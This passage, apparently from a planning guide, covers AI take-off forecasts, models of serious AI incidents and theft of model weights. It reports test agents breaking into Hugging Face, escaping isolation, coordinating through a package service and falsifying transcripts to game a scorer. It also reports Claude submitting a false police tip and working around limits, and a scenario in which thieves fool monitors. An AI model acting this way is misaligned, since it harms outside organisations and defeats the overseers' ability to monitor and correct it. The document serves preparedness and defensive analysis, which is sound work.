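AI research also includes plenty of work whose results can be checked. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that real training runs would gain far less, because the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was.

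The results in mathematics count against the claim that AI can only do routine work. They are weaker evidence about research that depends on experiments, since proving a theorem does not require waiting for a training run. Elsewhere in science there is little sign of acceleration. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed preprints and found the fastest growth in papers about AI itself. Papers did not contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and output per author had risen mostly because teams had grown.

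### Many copies at once

A company that has automated AI research can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. New copies start with the same knowledge as existing ones, and they can all share code and results immediately. The company's research workforce would probably grow faster than any before it.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) accepts that the workforce could expand this quickly but doubts that progress would keep up. In the usual models, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Yet no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test some changes before they can design others. In AI research, too, some calculations have to wait for others, and a million researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one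 model are especially likely to repeat work because they share biases.

The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools, such as faster chips and software that coordinates teams of agents. If these tools improve as quickly as the research workforce grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation speeds up progress without causing an explosion.

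Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents stop helping. Until somebody runs this test, his argument is mainly a reason to use a wider range of speeds. He also points out that automated researchers could become individually smarter and eventually more varied than human teams, which would speed up progress.

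Ideas also get harder to find, even with more researchers. One of METR's records tracks the exponent for how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Mathematicians lowered it from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024. Yudkowsky answers that such histories describe researchers whose intelligence stayed the same. He asks whether minds running a million times as fast would still need a year and a half to double the density of transistors. They surely would not, but faster minds would also use up the easy ideas sooner. The outcome depends on the balance between these two effects, which the ratio r in the previous section is meant to measure.

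### Computing power for experiments

Much AI research consists of training models to see what works. Millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. But better researchers may need fewer or smaller experiments to learn the same thing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested these views against the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from staff to compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes and extra researchers can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, they are complements and a fixed stock of chips limits research however many researchers there are. In that case, a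 software intelligence explosion would require improvements to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from company accounts where these exist and otherwise mostly from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They had no direct figures for research compute. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year.

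They then fitted two versions of the model. The baseline version uses compute itself as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The other version uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

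The same data can support both results. Suppose that the price of compute falls to a tenth, wages stay the same, and a company comes to use 100 times as much compute per researcher. This large shift towards the cheaper input suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2. Now suppose that the company's largest model has also grown 100-fold. An experiment at the scale of its largest model then costs ten times as much as before, yet the company still runs the same number per researcher. This suggests that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all, which means an elasticity of 0.

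Whitfill and Wu can't tell which version is right. The baseline uses somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should not change the result, and it does. The other version assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, and that assumption alone keeps the number of large experiments constant. The baseline's high estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, the elasticity fell to 0.89, below the dividing line.

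The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in the largest models. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scale, so small experiments could undervalue them. Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

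### A new method

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that the next method will matter more than the limits of today's language models. Nobody yet understands how the human brain learns, but its core method must be fairly simple, because the instructions fit into a small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes expects somebody to find a comparable method for machines.

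Byrnes thinks that once a new AI method can do anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence might need no more than 30 further person-years of research. He expects this to take between zero and two years. AI 2027 puts a similar gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes also guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. If he is right, a shortage of chips would hardly slow a take-off, and a government that watched only the large data centres would miss it.

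Critics answer that a weaker version of the method would come first, running inefficiently on huge clusters of chips, and that developers would combine it with language models. The core of a language model is also simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet developing it into today's systems took years of research. Byrnes replies that an unfinished version would do nothing that existing AI can't, so few people would notice it until it was almost complete. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom arrive this abruptly.

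Byrnes argued that a simple idea can stay hidden despite large rewards for finding it. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved although a proof would bring fame and a million dollars. The AI-assisted proof in November 2026 does not refute the general point. But Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, and the proof makes it more plausible that they could find a new method themselves. Planners should give this possibility its own scenario, because it would not show up in advance in the benchmark trends of today's models.

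### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After a new method is developed, companies have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Where mistakes are dangerous, they make these changes slowly, and with good reason.

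Anthropic accepts part of this. It writes in its essay that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. Even inside the company, people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became a bottleneck.

A fast take-off could happen inside a few companies that adopt AI quickly, even if the rest of the economy adopts it slowly. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a government can keep self-driving cars off the road for years but can't delay a dangerous system whose developer never asks for approval. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that companies might focus on automating their own research instead of selling AI to the wider economy, so that progress accelerates before most people know. Slow adoption would then make the take-off more surprising.

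Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about the economy, because revenue can grow long before customers reorganise their work. Their argument is a good reason to expect AI to affect jobs and output gradually, but a weaker reason to expect its capabilities to improve gradually.

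### What experts and forecasters expect

Surveys are better evidence of how much people disagree than of who is right. After the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow take-off a 69% chance, about four points less than before. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7. Yudkowsky evidently persuaded some readers, but the exchange contained arguments and no new data.

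More recent forecasts cover different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about when this will happen, not how fast progress would be afterwards, so it is compatible with Eli Lifland's estimate of a 30% chance that AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year.

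Forecasters can interpret even a carefully worded question differently. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI progress, defined by the growth of effective compute, was to become three times as fast for a two-year period before 2029. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), some participants' explanations suggested that they had still understood the question differently. A planner who averages such answers may be combining forecasts of different things.

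### From disagreement to weights

A planner should therefore begin with one precise question, such as how likely AI is to go far beyond human level within a year of taking over all research at a company. The planner can then estimate the answer in steps, one for each dispute above, giving each a range instead of a single figure.

| Question, assuming a yes to those above it | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
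| Can automated researchers make up for scarce compute? | 40% | 70% |
| Can enough of them work usefully at once? | 50% | 80% |
| Do ideas stay easy enough to find for a year? | 50% | 70% |
| Yes to all three | 10% | 39% |

A fast take-off could also happen if one of the answers is no, for example through a new method or a rapid increase in chips. If the planner gives that a chance of 5% to 15%, the total chance of a fast take-off is 15% to 48%. The ends of this range require an error in the same direction at every step, so the planner should use them to test a plan and not treat every figure in between as equally likely.

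Many decisions don't require a more precise estimate. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage in a fast take-off, but is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of a fast take-off is above 5%, and even the low estimate is 15%. If it would prevent only £30 million of damage, the chance would have to be above 33%, which is within the range of estimates. The disagreement then matters, and the planner could look for a cheaper version of the measure or pay for the experiments that would narrow the range.

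The planner can also decide in advance how new evidence should change the weights. Suppose the present weight on a fast take-off is 30%. The planner judges that public records of algorithms have a 60% chance of showing a clear acceleration by the end of 2027 if a fast take-off is coming, and a 30% chance if it is not. The weight should rise to 46% if the acceleration appears and fall to 20% if it does not. If companies are likely to keep their best algorithms secret, the two probabilities should be closer together, and either result should move the weight less.

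## Modelling a serious AI incident

A planner who has assigned a probability to a fast take-off still has to work out what could go wrong, whether or not one happens. "An AI system causes a disaster in 2028" is too vague to plan for, because the useful measures depend on how the disaster starts and who could stop it. It helps to treat an incident as a chain of seven links and write down an assumption about each.

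| Link | What the planner must specify | Sign of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What the system can do and reach, and which safeguards are off | Minor breaches of a barrier that should have held |
| Trigger | What starts the incident, and how often that happens | Trouble starts during routine work |
| Spread | What connects one system to the next, and how fast trouble travels | Supposedly separate systems fail together |
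| Detection | Who sees the signal, who has to understand it, and how long each step takes | An outsider notices first |
| Attribution | Who holds the evidence, and whether they would share it | The suspect or the motive changes |
| Containment | Who may shut the system down, and how many copies exist | Trouble returns after the repair |
| Harm | Who suffers, how badly, and what almost happened | Losses turn up where nobody was looking |

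One wrong assumption can undermine an otherwise sound crisis plan. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the example of pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as often happened with COVID-19. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers today, and asking who would detect this, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need.

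### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report, and three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company studying what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, so it relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other. This isolation had already failed in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and also saw forbidden internet access.

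The trigger was an ordinary mistake that left some of the test's tasks impossible. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these tasks. No criminal had ordered them to, so a planner whose scenario started with such an order would have been watching the wrong people.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. One of them started a new message board that evening, and more than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the group. A model that treats agents as independent would miss how this activity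 spreads from one agent to another. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way into another company's systems. A planner should expect about one intruder if the agents work alone, but a single success could lead to thousands of intruders if they share what they find.

OpenAI had several chances to detect the problem earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the package service as a message board, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought the service down, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the messages. The next alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the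 break-in, and it came from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI realised what its agents had done 23 days after the 27 June alert. Planners should therefore estimate separately how long people take to notice a signal and how long they take to understand it.

Attribution was quick once the two companies compared their evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI asked about credentials its investigators had found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation.

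In July, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. In August, METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to produce answers that would pass. But they expected the scorer to also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answers, and as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If METR is right, the agents attacked another company largely to get around a check that did not exist. METR's data missed a small part of the activity, and its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

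Containment failed at first. The agents set up their new message board a day after testing resumed. After 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the family responsible, but it found another version on 29 July. A scenario in which somebody simply switches the AI off would leave out the nine days from 20 to 29 July.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some of its credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered private source code and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release. If it had, it could also have harmed Hugging Face's users, so a planner should record this possibility along with the actual damage.

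### The false police tip

Other incidents do far less harm and stay hidden much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server with a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The trigger was thus similar to the one at OpenAI, and the harm differed because of later links in the chain.

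On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on random web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had prohibited logins, purchases and anything destructive, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

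Anthropic found the fake murder tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam. They called the delay unacceptable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) put the delay at two months.

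| Event | Break-in at Hugging Face | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident begins | 11 July | 18 July |
| Developer finds the first evidence | 19 July | 28 September |
| Developer informs the victim | 20 July | 7 October |
| Total delay | 9 days | 81 days |

Nearly all of the longer delay was in detection, so requiring developers to report an incident within a day of discovering it would have saved little more than a week. The tip did so little harm that no victim complained. A planner should worry about incidents that combine the two patterns by starting quietly and then growing. Harm that doubled every ten days would grow to slightly less than double in 9 days and about 270-fold in 81 days.

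### One signal, three explanations

Scenario writers usually distinguish three kinds of incident. In an accident, nobody intended the harm. In misuse, a person or a state used AI to cause harm. In a loss of control, people can no longer stop or correct the system, whatever anyone intended. These categories are easy to define, but responders have to act before they know which one applies.

OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for an attack on Hugging Face's servers, and that nobody had told them to attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the incident five days earlier, after seeing an AI agent move through its servers at high speed. Cyber Daily reported that the company said this matched the "agentic attacker" scenario its industry had been forecasting. That was a reasonable interpretation, and it suggested that someone was misusing the agent.

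The same first signal can fit all three explanations because it shows what a system is doing, but not who started it or whether that person can stop it.

| Explanation | What responders learn later | What they then need most |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | An operator did not know what its system was doing | The operator's help in shutting it down |
| Misuse | Somebody chose the target and may try again | Police or intelligence work against that person |
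| Loss of control | The operator has tried to stop the system and failed | Control of the computers on which copies run |

If all three would produce the signal equally often, observing it does not change their relative probabilities. The early response should therefore consist of steps that help in every case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists several, such as replacing stolen credentials, tightening access to its servers and informing law enforcement. Retaliating against a suspected foreign state would be a disastrous first step if the cause turned out to be a laboratory test. Mengesha and colleagues use intention as one axis for choosing scenarios, so their set always contains deliberate and unintended versions of each threat.

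### Gradual and sudden loss of control

The break-in was an accident, since OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. Planners also need to know how close such an incident comes to a loss of control. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a framework for judging this, with five levels of severity. The framework borrows a practice from intelligence agencies, which agree in advance on the signs that would indicate a coming attack.

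In IST's *Q&A* (2026), the framework's co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili explains that people may lose control in small steps. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people and later act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. The interview quotes Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 4 they begin to lose that ability, and the system may be hiding its actions or working against safety mechanisms.

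The events of July do not fit clearly on either side of this boundary. OpenAI regained control, which suggests level 3. But the agents had done real harm, and METR found that they had researched how to falsify their own transcripts and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of those it evaluated. They were trying to deceive the scorer, and METR does not describe a plan to escape from people, but false records would also mislead a human investigator. Planners should therefore record reversibility and concealment separately. The timing does fit Hemingway's line. About two months passed between the first attempt to get around the restrictions in May and the attack on Hugging Face, which then took hours.

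A gradual loss of control may have no trigger, so the planner has to track a quantity. Suppose staff check 90% of an AI system's important decisions in 2027, 60% in 2028 and 20% in 2029, because the number of decisions grows faster than the staff. The unchecked share rises from 10% to 80% without an incident. If the system then develops a serious fault, the failure will look sudden, although most of the decline in checking came earlier. IST's levels are most useful for slow declines like this. They help less after a capability jump, when a system might pass through the early levels between two meetings of the committee that monitors them, or conceal its behaviour well enough that nobody notices them.

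### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect such accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another so fast that there is little time to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, even if everybody is competent. Perrow called these accidents normal because they result from the system's design. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact.

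OpenAI's package service is a good example. The company used it partly to reduce agents' need for direct internet access, but the agents came into contact with each other through it. The attack was also tightly coupled, because any agent could immediately use what another had discovered.

The main objection to Perrow's theory comes from research on "high-reliability organisations". From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and a culture in which junior staff can halt an operation. If they are right, design makes accidents possible, but management largely determines how often they happen. Perrow's supporters reply that some of these good records are partly due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political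 scientist Scott Sagan documented a series of close calls with American nuclear weapons. Perrow's critics also complain that nobody has a reliable measure of complexity or coupling, so it is too easy to apply the labels after an accident.

Both views fit parts of the July record. Few people would have predicted that AI agents would meet through a package service. But staff knew about it by 27 June and could have stopped the test. OpenAI also admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for predicting how often accidents will happen. A planner can list the services that many AI agents share and ask what would happen if one of those services connected agents that should be separate.

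### Estimating how often serious incidents happen

Severe AI incidents are too few for a simple count to be informative, and calculating a rate requires a suitable denominator. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which models had compromised real systems, or about one in 47,000. A later search, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. For a company planning another 100,000 cybersecurity tests, the first rate implies about two incidents and the second practically none. The first rate is the better guide because it also comes from cybersecurity tests.

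Neither rate allows for a shared cause. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner, in which a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, so they are closer to one mistake than to four independent events. The planner should estimate how often such mistakes occur and how many incidents each one produces. For example, if one test set-up in 20 had the error, a company with 40 set-ups would expect two faulty ones. Each might cause no incidents or a dozen, depending on how many agents used it before somebody noticed the error.

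Near misses provide more data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports several other configuration errors that the company's models had used without compromising any outside system. Suppose a developer records 60 near misses a year, and between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 such events would end in serious harm. The expected number of serious incidents is then between 0.6 and 6 a year. Most of the uncertainty is in that fraction, which depends on what kept the near misses from causing serious harm. If a firewall stopped them all, they are weak evidence of what would happen if the firewall failed. Recorded near misses can also rise while a company becomes safer, because doubling its monitoring may double the number it records.

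The size of losses is also hard to model. In many fields, from earthquakes to data breaches, losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. A common model is the power law, in which the share of incidents with losses above x times some minimum is x^(−α). The smaller α (alpha) is, the more extreme the largest losses are. If an insurer has records of 50 AI incidents that each cost at least $1 million, and estimates α at 1, it should expect 0.5 incidents above $100 million in a set of that size (50 ÷ 100). But with 50 incidents, the insurer can only narrow α to between about 0.7 and 1.3, so the expected number could be anything from 0.13 to 2, and an estimate based on five incidents would be almost useless.

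The average of past losses is also a poor estimate of future losses when losses are heavy-tailed, because it is usually too low until the first extreme event and then jumps. Planners can instead choose a large but plausible loss and ask whether the organisation would survive it. There have been too few AI incidents to show whether their losses follow a power law, or whether small incidents and catastrophes have the same causes.

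Incident databases could eventually supply better figures, but their gaps are systematic. According to Fortune (2026), none of the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into knew about it until they were notified, so no database could have included those cases if Anthropic had not searched its records. Entry dates can also mislead. In the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines break-ins at three organisations between April and July into one entry dated 1 September. An analyst counting entries by month would see one incident in September and none in the spring. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases classify failures by cause and harm, which does not show a government what response each failure would have required.

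An analyst can estimate how many incidents are missing from AI incident databases by comparing two of them, a method that biologists use to count fish. If one database has 40 incidents, another has 30 and 20 appear in both, the first contains two-thirds of the second. If it also contains two-thirds of all incidents, there are about 60 in total, of which 10 are in neither database. This works only if the databases are independent. AI incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The method also cannot count incidents that nobody has noticed. The false police tip would have been one of these if Anthropic had not read its old logs.

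## Modelling the theft or leak of an AI model

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because they ran on computers it controlled. A developer has no such control over a stolen model. Within hours, the thief has a capability that took years to build, and the developer cannot take it back. The developer may not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place.

A leak can have the same effect as espionage. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download.

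### What a planner must specify

The planner first has to decide what the thief takes. The thief can use stolen weights at once, but they do not show how to train a better model. With stolen training methods, the thief has to train a model before getting any benefit, but can also use the methods for later models.

Methods are much easier to carry away than model weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, compares two terabytes of weights with one kilobyte of a company's most useful ideas, two billion times less data. Some methods can be passed on in a brief conversation or picked up from a glimpse of a screen, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

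The planner also needs to know how much computing power the thief has. Running a few copies of a model for hacking takes far fewer chips than using it to do research and train a successor. Finally, the planner needs to decide when the developer discovers the loss and whether the thief keeps the weights secret or passes them on.

### A front-runner eight months ahead

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of a rival, which maintains that gap by copying methods as they become public. On 1 January 2028, the rival steals the weights of the developer's newest model, and it gets them running a month later. The rival's progress from then on depends on its chips.

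If the rival has ample chips, the stolen model may help it match the front-runner's pace. The lead then falls from eight months to one and stays there.

If the rival has few chips and advances at half the front-runner's pace, it needs eight months to repeat what the front-runner achieves in the four months after the theft. Including the month of preparation, it reaches that point nine months after the theft, so the lead at the end of April is five months. The lead grows by a month every month and is back at eight months by August. The rival can then copy public methods again, and the lead stops growing.

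If the rival has plenty of chips but steals only methods, it might need two months to adapt its software and three for a training run, which would cut the lead to five months. A rival with few chips would need longer for the training run, though the methods would partly make up for the shortage. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, methods eight months ahead get about twice as much out of each chip.

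| What the rival steals | Lead just after the theft | Lead a year later | Front-runner's position if it pauses for three months at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 8 months | 5 months ahead |
| Weights, with ample chips | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months behind |
| Weights, with few chips | 1 month | 8 months | 1 month behind |
| Methods only, with ample chips | 5 months | 5 months | 2 months ahead |

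The incentive to race is strongest when the thief has ample chips. The front-runner loses first place if it pauses for more than a month, and the thief can hope to overtake it with a little extra effort. When the thief has few chips, the pressure on the front-runner is temporary. If the front-runner waits until May, it can pause for three months and stay ahead. However, the thief has a reason to use the model quickly, for example in cyberattacks, before it becomes outdated. A theft of methods changes the incentives least but is the hardest to notice. A front-runner unaware of the theft might still believe it leads by eight months, think a six-month pause is safe, and lose first place.

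Early discovery of a theft can therefore help or harm safety. A developer that does not know its weights were stolen may spend three months on safety tests and fall behind, while one that knows may skip the tests.

The least certain assumption is that a thief with ample chips can match the front-runner's pace. The weights do not include the developer's training code or its records of failed experiments. At 80% of the front-runner's pace, the thief would be four months behind after a year, rather than one month.

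### The theft in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, so its leaders have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the model from each. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

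An AI monitor notices the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The President adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan. In September, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, which appears to be working against the company, but DeepCent is only two months behind and a pause might give China the lead.

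The theft is plausible under the scenario's assumptions, because OpenBrain has prepared for criminals but faces a state with inside help. Dean also reports a strong consensus among people polled at security workshops that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

Immediate discovery is less certain. In the main story a monitor raises the alarm, but in a technical note to the same scenario the thieves fool or disable live monitoring, and Dean expects the US government to find out within a month. If nobody noticed the theft until the summer, there would be no retaliation in the spring. The scenario also makes attribution too easy. It calls the signs of a state operation "unmistakable", but Russia is trying to steal the same model at the time, so those signs alone would not show which state was responsible.

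Retaliation is a political choice. Cyberattacks cannot recover the weights, though they might slow the thief's research or deter another theft. A calmer response has a precedent. The theft of millions of US government personnel records came to light in 2015, and American officials linked it to China. The two countries then agreed not to steal trade secrets. The military moves around Taiwan depend on leaders choosing a harsher course.

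The argument against a pause is the weakest step. DeepCent's AI speeds up research tenfold in August, two months after OpenBrain's did. But DeepCent advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace because it has fewer chips, so it would need about four months to cover OpenBrain's last two months of progress. OpenBrain could therefore pause for about four months before DeepCent caught up. By then the Americans have also caught the spy DeepCent relied on for the design of Agent-3. Leaders under pressure might still think only of the two-month gap, and designing a safer replacement for Agent-4 might take longer than four months. A planner who borrows the episode should still calculate how long a pause could last instead of assuming it equals the gap.

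In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, DeepCent is more than six months behind and also steals Agent-2, but the same group wrote both scenarios.

### How well developers protect their models

Planners usually describe a developer's defences with the five security levels from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker the developer should be able to stop.

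| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers without a special interest in the target | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Intelligence agencies in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

For AI 2027, Dean defined the levels more precisely. A developer reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding attacker from stealing its weights within two months. At that threshold, an attacker who made six independent attempts in a year would still have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

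In April 2025 Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and thought Google might be at SL3. He estimated that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months even with a top-priority government effort. That is longer than the eight-month lead in the example, so a developer that started only once its model was worth stealing would not reach SL5 in time.

Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, which it described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its plans included requiring a colleague's approval for access to weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders. In the same month, however, the company excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats this standard must stop, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The thieves in AI 2027 rely on such an insider.

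Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company still commits to its existing protections whatever its competitors do, but now only recommends SL4 for the industry as a whole. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers SL5 impossible at present. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market pressure alone will not bring it about. A developer has good reason to protect its own profits, but other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

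Governments require little of developers in securing model weights. California's 2025 law SB 53 makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights but does not set a minimum level of security. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the export controls that the US government introduced in January 2025 on the weights of advanced closed models. The government announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the export category for weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a voluntary draft that draws on official standards for rooms holding classified information.

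Protecting methods is even harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few employees have a complete method. Preventing theft by the most capable states could also require isolated buildings, close vetting of staff, and limits on travel and remote work. These measures would slow research, so a planner who assumes them should also assume that the front-runner's lead grows more slowly.

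### Open release and distillation

Rivals can also get a strong model by waiting for a developer to release comparable weights. Nobody can recall released weights any more than stolen ones, but the developer chooses the release date and can prepare for it, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data.

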